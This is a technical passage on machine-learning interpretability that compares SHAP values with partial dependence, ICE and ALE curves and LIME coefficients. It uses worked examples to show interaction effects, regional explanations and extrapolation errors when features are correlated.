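A model with two features has only two orders in which to reveal them. If x₁ comes first, its contribution is the PD value minus the mean prediction. If it comes second, its contribution is the full prediction minus the average prediction when only x₂ is known. This last average runs over all values of x₁ in the data while x₂ stays as it is, so it is the mean height of the observation's own ICE curve for x₁. The SHAP value is therefore

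φ₁ = ½ · [ PD₁(x₁) − E f(X) ] + ½ · [ f(x₁, x₂) − mean of the observation's ICE curve ].

We call the first bracket the PD reading and the second the ICE reading. For the loan applicant's income, the PD reading is 14 − 10 = 4 and the ICE reading is 22 − 16 = 6. The next table gives both readings of x₁ for the four-row example, whose mean prediction is 7.

| Row | Prediction | PD value | Mean of own ICE curve | PD reading | ICE reading | SHAP value of x₁ |
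|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −6 | −1.5 | −3.75 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | −3 | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| (3, 2) | 17 | 10 | 9.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.25 |

For the row (3, 2), SHAP attributes more to x₁ than the PD curve does, because this row's high x₂ makes its prediction unusually sensitive to x₁. At the row (2, 1), the PD curve equals the mean prediction, but the SHAP value for x₁ is positive. Over the four rows, the SHAP values average zero and the PD readings average −1.5. This difference is the offset between the two ways of centring a PD curve.

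With more than two features there are more orders, but the average of the PD and ICE readings is still the exact SHAP value if no interaction involves more than two features. This follows from a result that Hu and Wang (2023) prove in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*. In the decomposition, the PD reading contains the one-feature term and no interactions, while the ICE reading contains that term and the whole of every interaction that involves the feature. Averaging them gives each interaction a weight of one half, which is the weight SHAP gives to two-way terms.

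SHAP gives a three-way term a weight of a third, so the average of the two readings, which gives it a half, overstates its contribution by a sixth of the term's value. With three-way terms, the SHAP value can also fall outside the range between the two readings. Suppose that, for one observation, a feature's two-way terms add up to 6 and its three-way terms to −6. Both readings equal the one-feature term, but the SHAP value is higher by 6/2 − 6/3 = 1.

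### One observation, several correct answers

Hiabu and colleagues use the same formula, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, to show how much these quantities can differ. Both features now have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. For the observation (1, −0.7), the model predicts 1 − 0.7 − 1.4 = −1.1.

The mean prediction is 2 · 0.3 = 0.6, because the average of x₁·x₂ is the correlation, 0.3. The PD curve for x₁ is the line v, since x₂ averages zero. At v = 1 its height is 1, so the PD reading is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The observation's ICE curve is v − 0.7 − 1.4v = −0.4v − 0.7, whose mean over the data is −0.7. At v = 1 its height is −1.1, so the ICE reading is −1.1 − (−0.7) = −0.4. The SHAP value is the average of 0.4 and −0.4, which is 0.

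| Quantity for x₁ | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the PD curve | 1 | If x₁ rose by 1 in every observation, how much would the average prediction change? |
| Slope of the ICE curve | −0.4 | If x₁ rose by 1 in this observation, how much would its prediction change? |
| PD reading | 0.4 | With x₁ set to 1 everywhere, how far is the average prediction from the mean prediction? |
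| ICE reading | −0.4 | How far is this prediction from the average it would have with other values of x₁ from the data? |
| SHAP value | 0 | What share of the gap between this prediction and the mean goes to x₁? |

(The slope of the ICE curve and the ICE reading are equal here only because x₁ lies exactly one unit above its mean.)

All of these numbers are correct. The two slopes have opposite signs because raising x₁ increases the prediction for most observations but decreases it for those with x₂ below −0.5. Hiabu and colleagues call the SHAP value of 0 "quite misleading", since x₁ plainly affects the output. The value misleads a reader who takes it to mean that x₁ has no influence, but it is correct as x₁'s share of the gap, because SHAP assigns the whole gap of −1.7 to x₂.

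A feature can also have a nonzero SHAP value where its ICE curve is flat. For the observation (1, −0.5), the ICE curve is v − 0.5 − v = −0.5, so no change to x₁ would alter the prediction. The PD reading is still 0.4 and the ICE reading is 0, so the SHAP value is 0.2. An analyst who used this positive attribution to find features that could change the prediction would wrongly pick x₁.

The attribution also depends on the population. In this example, φ₁ = x₁ + x₁·x₂ − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the features. For (1, −0.7), the SHAP value would be 0.3 if the features were uncorrelated and −0.3 at a correlation of 0.6. Only the mean prediction differs between the two cases; the model, the observation and both slopes are the same. An attribution's sign is therefore weak evidence of the direction in which a feature moves a prediction.

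### Reading a trend from a SHAP dependence plot

Analysts often try to read the direction of an effect from a SHAP dependence plot. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail for a model that predicts heart disease. The team plotted the SHAP values of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values rose with age. But when they varied only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. A doctor relying on the plot might therefore wrongly conclude that the model would assign this patient a higher risk if they were older.

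This is because the plot shows only the SHAP value for age. When age changes, the SHAP values of the other features can change too, and the prediction moves by the sum of all these changes. Günther and colleagues suggest, for instance, that exercise-induced angina might raise the model's predicted risk only at certain ages.

The example with two features behaves in the same way. If x₂ stays at −0.7, then φ₁ = 0.3·x₁ − 0.3, which rises by 0.3 per unit of x₁. The other SHAP value, φ₂ = x₂ + x₁·x₂ − 0.3, falls by 0.7 per unit. Together they produce the ICE slope of −0.4. The rise of 0.3 is halfway between the PD slope of 1 and the ICE slope of −0.4, as the average of the two readings implies. (If the features are normally distributed, the average SHAP value at each x₁ traces the centred ALE curve, not the PD curve.)

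Agreement at every observation requires an additive model. If each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the prediction is a constant plus one function per feature, which is what additive means. Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version for a limited region, such as a patient and similar patients. If the variance that each feature leaves unexplained in its own SHAP value averages at most ε over the region, an additive model matches f there with a mean squared error of at most d²·ε, where d is the number of features. For a lender with four features and an unexplained standard deviation of one percentage point in each SHAP value, the root mean squared error is at most four points. A model with strong interactions overall may therefore still give SHAP values that follow the curves among similar applicants.

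### What LIME should match

A LIME coefficient is naturally compared with a slope, and the width of LIME's neighbourhood determines which slope it should match. SHAP values are not slopes, and Bordt and von Luxburg stress that they are unrelated to the model's gradient at the observation.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a version of LIME that draws artificial observations from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It weights each one by exp(−distance² / 2ν²), where ν is the width. The weighted sample has its centre at

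(ν²·μ + σ²·ξ) / (ν² + σ²),

where ξ is the observation to explain. With a small ν the centre lies at the observation, and with a large ν it moves to the mean of the data.

We can use this formula to find the slope LIME would report for x₁ at the observation (1, −0.7) if it fitted a line directly to the feature values. That slope is 1 + 2c₂, where c₂ is the centre's second coordinate. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, c₂ = −0.7 / (1 + ν²), so the slope is 1 − 1.4 / (1 + ν²).

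| Width ν | LIME slope for x₁ |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| very large | 1.00 |

A very local LIME explanation reproduces the ICE slope, and a very wide one reproduces the PD slope. In between, the coefficient passes through zero at a width of about 0.63, so an analyst who chose that width would conclude that x₁ doesn't matter. The match with the PD slope at large widths is specific to this model. In general, a wide neighbourhood gives some weighted average of slopes, and the weights depend on how LIME draws its samples.

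A decision tree has no useful slope at a single point, so the analyst should measure how much its ICE curve changes over a distance similar to LIME's kernel width.

Most users of LIME on tabular data don't get slopes, because the software by default divides each feature into four bins at its quartiles. Garreau and von Luxburg analyse this default version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). The linear model's inputs record only whether each artificial observation falls into the same bin as the original on each feature. The explanation therefore stays the same as long as the original observation remains in its bins, and can change completely when it crosses a boundary. The paper cites work showing that LIME without bins is close to gradient-based methods, which compute slopes. The R package iml skips the binning.

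The formula in *Explaining the Explainer* implies that, with bins, LIME's coefficient for a feature in a linear model is the slope times the difference between the feature's average inside the bin and its average outside. In the worked example, if the features are normally distributed, x₁ = 1 falls in the top quarter, where x₁ averages about 1.27, compared with −0.42 elsewhere. With a very wide neighbourhood, LIME would therefore give x₁ a coefficient of about 1.7, although the average slope is 1. For an observation in the bottom quarter, the coefficient would be about −1.7.

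A binned coefficient is thus closer to an attribution than to a slope, and its sign shows whether the feature's current range raises or lowers the prediction relative to other ranges. It should therefore be checked against the difference between the curve's average height inside the bin and its average height outside. If the edges of the bin are equally far from the centre of the weighted sample, these averages are equal and the coefficient is zero, however steep the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that changing the width alone can give an important feature a zero coefficient in this way.

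### What changes with conditional SHAP

The split that Hiabu and colleagues chose corresponds to interventional SHAP. Bordt and von Luxburg show that other versions of SHAP correspond to other splits. Each version has a rule for v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Rules that use only the known values and return the full prediction when all features are known correspond one-to-one with splits of the model into terms. Under every such rule, the Shapley value shares each interaction term equally among its features.

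Bordt and von Luxburg also define higher-order Shapley explanations, which assign separate values to groups of features. If the rule is interventional, an explanation of order n recovers any model whose interactions involve at most n features. Ordinary SHAP values are the case n = 1, so they recover additive models. SHAP values alone don't show whether a model has interactions, because different models can produce the same values for an observation.

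With conditional SHAP, this guarantee holds only if the features are independent. The one-feature term becomes

mⱼ(xⱼ) = E[ f(X) | Xⱼ = xⱼ ] − E[ f(X) ],

which is the M curve minus the mean prediction, where the interventional version has the PD curve. Bordt and von Luxburg illustrate the consequence with the additive model f = x₁ + x₂ and two standardised normal features with correlation ρ. Interventional SHAP gives φ₁ = x₁. Conditional SHAP gives

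φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2) · x₁ − (ρ/2) · x₂.

The conditional split contains an interaction term, −ρ(x₁ + x₂), although the model has no interaction. Hu and Wang attribute this to conditional SHAP violating the assumption that a feature should not affect a function's expected value if the function doesn't use it. Here, knowing x₁ changes the expected value of the term x₂.

Under interventional SHAP, vertical scatter in a dependence plot indicates an interaction, but under conditional SHAP it can also arise from correlation between features. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, two observations with x₁ = 0 get different SHAP values for x₁, −0.15 when x₂ = 1 and 0.15 when x₂ = −1, even though the model contains no interaction.

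For the earlier model with the product term and the observation (1, −0.7), conditional SHAP attributes about 0.41 to x₁ if the features are normally distributed, whereas interventional SHAP attributes 0. The 0.41 is the average of x₁'s contributions under the two orders of revealing the features, 1.3 and −0.48. The first contribution is the M value of 1.9 minus the mean prediction of 0.6. The second is the prediction minus its expected value given x₂. This expected value differs from the mean of the ICE curve because it averages only over values of x₁ that tend to occur with x₂ = −0.7. Neither contribution can be read off a PD or ICE curve, so a mismatch between conditional SHAP and these curves is not evidence of an error unless the features are independent.

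## What does an average curve hide?

A PD curve is an average of ICE curves, and effects with opposite signs cancel in an average. If extra debt raised the predicted risk for half of a lender's applicants and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the PD curve for debt would be flat, even though debt affected every prediction. An ALE curve averages local changes, so it can be flat for the same reason.

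### A flat curve that fits nobody

Goldstein and colleagues simulated an extreme case of this. They drew 1,000 observations of three independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and generated the outcome as

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise,

where 1(X₃ ≥ 0) is 1 if X₃ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The slope of X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and −5 + 10 = 5 when it isn't. About half the observations fall on each side, so the average slope is close to zero.

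They then trained a gradient boosting model on these data. Its PD curve for X₂ was nearly flat, as if the model hardly used the feature. The ICE curves formed two clear groups, one rising in a roughly straight line and the other falling.

The same thing happened with real data from a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks, and the PD curve for the type of treatment was flat. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

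### Centred and derivative ICE plots

ICE curves start at different heights because the observations differ in their other features. When hundreds of curves overlap, their slopes are hard to compare. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem.

A centred ICE plot removes the differences in height. The analyst picks a reference value v*, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature, and subtracts each curve's height at that point:

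centred ICEᵢ(v) = ICEᵢ(v) − ICEᵢ(v*).

In the four-row example, the ICE curves for x₁ were v, 3v + 1, 3v + 1 and 5v + 2. Centring them at v* = 0 gives v, 3v, 3v and 5v, which all start at zero and spread to 3, 9, 9 and 15 at v = 3.

A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve at each value of the feature. For the four rows, it consists of horizontal lines at 1, 3, 3 and 5. A second panel plots the standard deviation of the slopes, which shows where in the feature's range interactions occur. In the simulation, the slopes of the ICE curves for X₃ varied widely only where X₃ was between about −0.025 and 0.025, because the direction of X₂'s effect switches when X₃ crosses zero.

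If a feature doesn't interact with any other, its ICE curves are parallel and their derivative curves coincide, so the PD curve is a fair reference for every observation. The PD curve alone can't show whether the ICE curves are parallel. For example, X₂ in the simulation has the same flat PD curve as a feature the model ignores.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that differences between patients' ICE curves may come from noise or overfitting instead of real clinical differences. This matters less when checking an attribution, which has to describe the model's predictions even if the model is overfitted. To test whether an interaction exists in the data, Goldstein and colleagues suggest a line-up. They simulate 19 datasets without the interaction, retrain the model on each, and hide the real ICE plot among the 19 new ones. A viewer who picks out the real plot has evidence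 of an interaction at the 5% level. The real plot for the depression trial was easy to pick out.

### Measuring the spread

The standard deviation of the centred curves is a simple measure of their spread. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) computes the variance of the individual effects at each grid value, averages it over the grid and takes the square root. The result is in the units of the prediction. For X₂ in the simulation's formula, it is about 2.9 if each curve is centred on its own mean, although the average effect is zero.

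*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) measures how much each ICE curve varies along its length, then computes the mean and spread of this quantity across observations. In the simulation, the mean would also be about 2.9, which would show that X₂ matters. But the spread would be zero because the rising and falling curves vary equally, so the analyst would miss the change of direction.

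The best-known interaction measure is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built from PD functions. It measures the size of the interaction term for features j and k, which is the gap between their PD surface and the sum of their PD curves, with all three centred to average zero:

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [ PDⱼₖ(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, xₖ⁽ⁱ⁾) − PDⱼ(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − PDₖ(xₖ⁽ⁱ⁾) ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, xₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)².

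It is the fraction of the surface's variance that the two curves don't explain. A second version uses the full model in place of the surface to test whether a feature interacts with any other feature.

For X₂ and X₃ in the simulation's formula, H² is 1 because both PD curves are flat and the features' joint effect is entirely interaction. In the four-row example, the ICE slopes range from 1 to 5, but H² is 9/158, or about 0.06, because the features' large separate effects increase the denominator. A low H-statistic therefore doesn't mean that the PD curve describes every observation well.

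This dependence on the separate effects can also distort rankings. In a simulation in *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), weakening one feature's separate effect raised its H-statistic even though its interactions were unchanged. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) found that the H-statistic ranked two pairs of irrelevant features above the pair that interacted. This is probably because the formula divides one tiny number by another when neither feature matters much, which makes the result unstable (*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, 2020). Correlated features can also inflate the statistic because they bias the PD curves (*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, 2021).

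There is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H can even exceed 1. Friedman and Popescu estimate what values of H would arise by chance. They fit a model without interactions, use it to generate artificial datasets, retrain the full model on each and recompute H. This requires retraining the model many times, ten in their example.

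### One curve per region

The H-statistic can identify which features interact, but it doesn't show what their effects look like. Regional methods divide the observations into groups with similar ICE curves and draw one average curve per group. REPID does this with a decision tree. For a chosen feature, the steps are:

1. Compute every observation's ICE curve on a grid of values v₁, …, v_K.
2. Subtract each curve's own mean, so that only differences in shape remain.
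3. For a group of observations N, average the centred curves and add up the squared distances from that average: R(N) = Σₖ Σᵢ [ centred ICEᵢ(vₖ) − group average(vₖ) ]².
4. Try splitting the group at every threshold of every other feature, and add up R for the two resulting parts.
5. Keep the split with the smallest total, and repeat the search within each part.

For x₁ in the four-row example, R is 40 before any split. Splitting on x₂ between 0 and 1 isolates the row with slope 1 and reduces the total to 13.3. Splitting between 1 and 2 instead isolates the row with slope 5 and gives the same total. With both splits, the curves within each group are identical, so R is zero.

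Herbinger and colleagues proved that R depends only on the interactions that involve the chosen feature. They tested the method on 500 simulated observations of six independent features, with

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 8·X₂ + 8·X₂·1(X₁ > 0) + 16·X₂·1(X₃ = 0) + noise,

where X₃ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The slope of X₂ can be −8, 0, 8 or 16. They trained a random forest and applied REPID to X₂.

| Split | Share of R removed in the experiment | Share expected from the formula |
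|---|---|---|
| On X₃ | 83.5% | 80% |
| On X₁, in both halves | 14.0% | 20% |
| Total | 97.5% | 100% |

We computed the last column from the four possible slopes. REPID found both interacting features in the right order and ignored the three irrelevant ones.

In a model of survival on the Titanic, the PD curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the passengers by sex, class and fare, among other features. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival dropped steeply between childhood and their twenties. For women in the upper and middle classes, it stayed high at every age. The split reduced R by 64%, so the regional curves still left more than a third of the spread unexplained.

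REPID finds separate regions for each feature, which is inconvenient when an analyst wants to explain several. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which adds up R over several features and looks for regions that suit them all. GADGET can also use SHAP values or the local changes behind an ALE curve in place of centred ICE curves. A feature's local effect must contain only terms that involve that feature, which rules out uncentred ICE curves because their heights also reflect other features.

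GADGET needs a list of features that might interact, and a long list makes it slow and prone to finding spurious interactions. Herbinger and colleagues therefore offer a test called PINT, which repeatedly shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and recomputes R. This shows how much spread arises from noise and correlation alone, and the analyst keeps only the features whose spread exceeds that level.

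The Python package Effector automates this procedure. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it on a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The individual effects of the hour of day typically deviated from their average curve by 96 rentals. The package split the data into working and non-working days, then divided these groups further by year and temperature, which reduced the deviation to 55. The curve for working days has two commuting peaks, while the curve for non-working days has a single leisure peak.

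Effector also estimates the share of the variance in the network's predictions that the curves reproduce, which was 70.3% with one curve per feature and 90.2% with regional curves. The package keeps a split only if it raises this share by at least one percentage point. Splitting the curve for working day would have added 5.5 points on its own, but nothing after the split for hour, because both splits describe the same interaction.

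### RHALE: a measure of spread for ALE

An ALE plot has no individual curves like those behind a PD plot, so a reader can't see whether a flat section hides opposite effects. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, add the standard deviation of the local slopes at each value of the feature:

σ²(z) = Var( ∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ).

They applied this to 100 observations from Goldstein and colleagues' simulation. The ALE curve for X₂ was flat, but the local slopes clustered around −5 and 5, giving a σ of about 5.

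The estimate depends on the width of the intervals. In a wide interval, the average slope may change from one end to the other, and the formula wrongly counts that change as spread between observations. A narrow interval contains too few observations for a stable estimate. RHALE therefore chooses intervals of varying width, wide where the slope is constant and narrow where it changes.

Moving X₃ from just below zero to just above it changes the prediction by 10·X₂, yet RHALE gave X₃ a flat curve with no spread. Gkolemis and colleagues took this to confirm that X₃ is unrelated to the output. RHALE misses the change because it is a jump, and the derivative is zero on both sides of it. Goldstein and colleagues' derivative ICE plot showed the jump because they estimated the slopes from a fitted model's predictions at neighbouring values. Zero spread in RHALE is therefore weak evidence when a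 model predicts in steps, as decision trees do.

The spread can be large even when almost all effects have the same direction. In a model of Californian house prices, the effects of latitude and median income varied widely, but higher latitude lowered the predicted price and higher income raised it in almost all cases. A SHAP value that contradicts the average curve would be more suspect in that model than in the simulation.

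### Choosing a fairer reference

An attribution that differs from the average curve may be right. Suppose the model has learned the formula exactly, and consider a simulated observation with X₂ = 0.8 and X₃ = 0.5. The mean prediction is zero, and the table compares the values that different methods give for X₂.

| Quantity for X₂ | Value |
|---|---|
| PD curve over all observations | 0 |
| SHAP value, with all observations as background data | 2 |
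| The observation's ICE curve, centred on its own mean | 4 |
| PD curve over observations with X₃ ≥ 0 | 4 |
| SHAP value, with only observations with X₃ ≥ 0 as background data | 4 |

The ICE curve and the regional curve show that X₂ raises this prediction, although an analyst who compared the SHAP value of 2 with the PD curve would suspect an error. Both curves are twice as high as the SHAP value because SHAP gives half of the interaction to X₃. In a similar simulation with GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues found that the SHAP values had half the slope of the regional PD curves.

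The last row shows how to remove this difference. When the background data come only from the observation's region, and the features don't interact within that region, SHAP values and the regional PD curve agree up to a constant. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* to reconcile explanation methods, by searching for regions where the model is nearly additive. However, regional background data also change the baseline of the SHAP values. For a loan applicant in a low-income region, they explain why the predicted risk differs from the average for low-income applicants rather than the average for everyone.

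An attribution that departs from the average can also be wrong. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect locally important features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. The ICE curve helps check such an attribution because it shows directly how the prediction responds to the feature.

But an ICE curve can pass through feature combinations that rarely occur in the data. In Goldstein and colleagues' model of wine quality, the curves for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then rose again, but no observed low-alcohol wine lay in the rising section. In an example from *Global Effect*, a tutorial for the Effector package, x₃ is almost equal to x₁, and some ICE curves for x₁ separate from the rest only because they combine a negative x₁ with a positive x₃. A regional method could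 treat such a gap as a real difference between groups when it is not.

Regional curves have a different weakness: an analyst can keep changing the region until the curve agrees with the attribution. If the region contains only the observation being explained, its prediction is the regional average, so every SHAP value is zero, and so is the centred regional curve at that point. The two then agree perfectly, whatever the model does. GRANITE, a 2026 framework by Herbinger and colleagues, selects regions by how closely two explanations agree within them. This helps show where a disagreement comes from, but agreement in those regions can't independently confirm either explanation.

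To avoid this, the analyst can fix the regions before looking at the attribution, using a criterion such as R that depends only on the ICE curves. A minimum group size and a minimum improvement per split keep the regions from becoming too small. Decision trees can change considerably with small changes in the data, so repeating the search on resampled observations is a useful check on whether it finds the same regions.

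## What goes wrong with partial dependence when features are correlated?

A PD curve combines each value of a feature with the other features of every row in the data. If the features are correlated, many of these altered rows contain values that never occur together, such as (3, 0) in the four-row example. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give a more extreme example in which a model that uses both sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men.

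The training data did little to determine the model's prediction for such a row. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, point out that the average weights this prediction the same as one for a realistic row. Suppose a trained model matches the formula x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ everywhere except at (3, 0), where it predicts 43 instead of 3. The PD value at x₁ = 3 then doubles from 10 to 20. Held-out data from the same population wouldn't reveal the fault, because they contain no such row.

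A milder version of the problem can arise even when features are independent, because an equally spaced grid may include points in a range with no observations.

### Two experiments with a known answer

Apley and Zhu tested how much extrapolation matters by training models on data from a known function. Their first experiment, the same one that showed how M plots mix effects, used 200 observations, the outcome x₁ + x₂² and a tree with 100 leaves, which was about the best size by cross-validation. The observations lie along a segment of the line x₂ = x₁, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each feature. The correct curve is a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂.

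If the segment runs from 0 to 1, about 95% of real observations with x₁ = 0.3 have an x₂ between 0.16 and 0.44. The PD average at x₁ = 0.3 uses all 200 values of x₂, and more than two-thirds of them lie outside that range, where the model is mostly extrapolating.

The ALE curves came close to the true line and the true parabola. The PD curve for x₁ was much too high at low values of x₁, and the PD curve for x₂ was much too low at low values of x₂. Both errors came from corners of the feature space that had no data. The low end of the x₁ curve depends on predictions at points with low x₁ and high x₂, which the tree overestimated. At (0, 1), for example, the true value is 1, but a leaf that extends there from the data around (1, 1) predicts about 2. The low end of the x₂ curve depends on the opposite corner, which the tree underestimated. The true value at (1, 0) is also 1, but a leaf that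 extends there from the data around (0, 0) predicts about 0.

In the second experiment, Apley and Zhu added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and trained a neural network with ten hidden units. They repeated this 50 times, each time with 200 new observations. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but in many repetitions the PD curves were so inaccurate that they were of little use for understanding either feature.

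The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, close to the limit of about 0.972 that noise set for even a perfect model. A PD curve can therefore be unreliable even when the model is highly accurate. However, correlation does not always make the curve unreliable, since PD and ALE gave nearly identical plots for Apley and Zhu's census data.

### Why the type of model matters

A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training observations in a leaf, so its predictions level off outside the data. *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) shows this in random forests and boosted trees with a single feature.

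With two correlated features, the levelling off produces a systematic bias. Hooker and Mentch simulated 200 observations of two features with a correlation of about 0.9 and an outcome that depended only on x₁. They trained a random forest, which averages many trees, and repeated the procedure 100 times. Where there were data, the predictions correctly changed with x₁ and hardly at all with x₂, but in the corners without data they changed with x₂ too.

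This happens because different trees extend their predictions into the same corner from different sides. At (1, 0), the true value is 1. Trees whose leaves extend there from the data around (1, 1) predict about 1, while those whose leaves extend there from the data around (0, 0) predict about 0. With equal numbers of each, the forest predicts about 0.5. The forest's curves therefore exaggerated the influence of x₂, and averaging over many forests doesn't help because they all err in the same direction.

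Neural networks trained on the same kind of data had a different problem, which was that their predictions varied much more between networks in the empty corners than near the data. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the networks behave like high-degree polynomials, which can swing widely outside the range of the data. Averaging many networks may cancel some of the error, but an analyst usually has to explain just one network.

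A linear model without interactions behaves the same way in the corners as it does elsewhere. Hooker and Mentch confirm that its PD and ICE slopes equal its coefficients however strongly the features are correlated. The coefficients may still be poorly determined, since a regression on two nearly equal features can predict well with many different pairs of coefficients.

More data can reduce the problem but does not always remove it. Hooker and Mentch varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 and measured permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and so queries the model at the same unlikely combinations as PD. Larger samples eliminated the exaggerated importance of the correlated features when correlations were low, but only reduced it when they were high.

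### How SHAP and LIME can share the error

Interventional SHAP fills in absent features from other rows, so it also evaluates the model at unlikely combinations of feature values. In the example with the faulty prediction of 43 at (3, 0), the SHAP value of x₁ for the row (3, 2) rises from 5.25 to 10.25, although the prediction for that row is still 17. The PD value for x₁ = 3 also rises because it uses the same faulty prediction, so it does not independently confirm the higher SHAP value.

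Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an extreme case in the Boston housing data, which contain 506 observations of 13 features and have an average house value of about $22,500. They trained a linear regression with an interaction term for every pair of features. Its R² on test data was 0.92, the highest of the three models they studied.

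For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the SHAP value of the property-tax rate was 448. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, here roughly 6.0 − 22.5 = −16.5, so those of the other twelve features came to about −464. Borgonovo and colleagues found that the predictions behind the 448 went as low as −1,000, a price of minus one million dollars. Products of features can grow very large at combinations outside the data. Extrapolation had little effect on the SHAP values of their neural network and random forest.

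Hiabu and colleagues note that two models that agree wherever there are data can have different SHAP values. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every observation and each have a mean of 5. The four models below then make identical predictions for every real observation, including 8 for the observation (8, 8).

| Model | Prediction at (8, 8) | PD slope for x₁ | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
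|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 8 | 2 | 6 | −3 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 8 | 11 | 33 | −30 |

All four models are additive, so the SHAP values match the PD curves exactly, apart from the constant. No observation could show which of the four sets of explanations describes the real relationship. The match confirms that the software computed both the SHAP values and the PD curves correctly for each model, but it gives no evidence that the data support either.

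It is less clear whether LIME has the same weakness. Hooker and Mentch wrote that it avoids extrapolation because it approximates the model's slope near the observation. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) remark in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* that dependent features can cause similar problems for LIME as for SHAP. Hooker and Mentch's description fits a version of LIME that samples only a small neighbourhood.

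LIME's default version for tabular data draws each feature separately from its whole range, then weights the artificial observations. With four bins per feature and two nearly equal features, most real observations fall into 4 of the 16 combinations of bins, while about three-quarters of LIME's artificial observations fall into the other 12. The weights make this worse because they depend on how many features have changed bins. An artificial observation in which only one of the two features has changed bins gets more weight than one in which both have changed together, although the second is more realistic.

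ICE curves extrapolate in the same way, but they show where the extrapolation happens. The faulty prediction of 43 would appear as a jump at the far end of the curve for the row (0, 0), a long way from that row's actual value of x₁. The PD curve averages the same error with three sound predictions.

### True to the model or true to the data

A defender of PD can reply that the curve correctly describes the fitted model, because the average should include whatever the model predicts, even 43 at (3, 0). By this standard, the PD curves in Apley and Zhu's experiments accurately described the tree and the networks, though not x₁ + x₂². Hooker and Mentch's result for linear models supports this defence, since PD gives the right answer when applied to the true linear function. The errors arise when a flexible model has learned something other than the true function in regions without data.

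This defence matters for auditing. A lender using the model 11x₁ − 10x₂ would see ordinary predictions until the first applicant whose two values differed. If x₁ rose from 8 to 9 while x₂ stayed at 8, the prediction would jump from 8 to 19. An auditor could detect this sensitivity from the PD slope of 11, but would miss it with a method that evaluated the model only where there were data. Molnar and colleagues accept that extrapolation can be the right choice for studying how sensitive a model is outside the data distribution.

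However, the model's predictions for impossible feature combinations are of little use to someone who wants to know how it treats actual applicants. In a region with no data, the tree's prediction depends on where its splits happened to fall. A PD curve can include such predictions in its average, so it can be calculated correctly and still not show how the model treats actual applicants.

Restricting an explanation to regions with data also has a drawback. Hiabu and colleagues argue that such an explanation must depend on the correlations between features, so it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues compared interventional and conditional SHAP in loan and gene experiments, and called the interventional version true to the model and the conditional version true to the data. Molnar and colleagues use the same labels and add that conditional methods are not true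 to the model.

Michiels and colleagues dispute that last point, arguing that conditional SHAP is true to both because it explains the model together with the dependencies in the data. They imagine a risk model f = x₁ in two settings. In court, x₁ records whether a convict has reoffended before and x₂ records race. The explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model doesn't use it. In hospital, x₁ records a high heart rate and x₂ records obesity. They would give obesity some credit for a predicted heart attack, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted risk.

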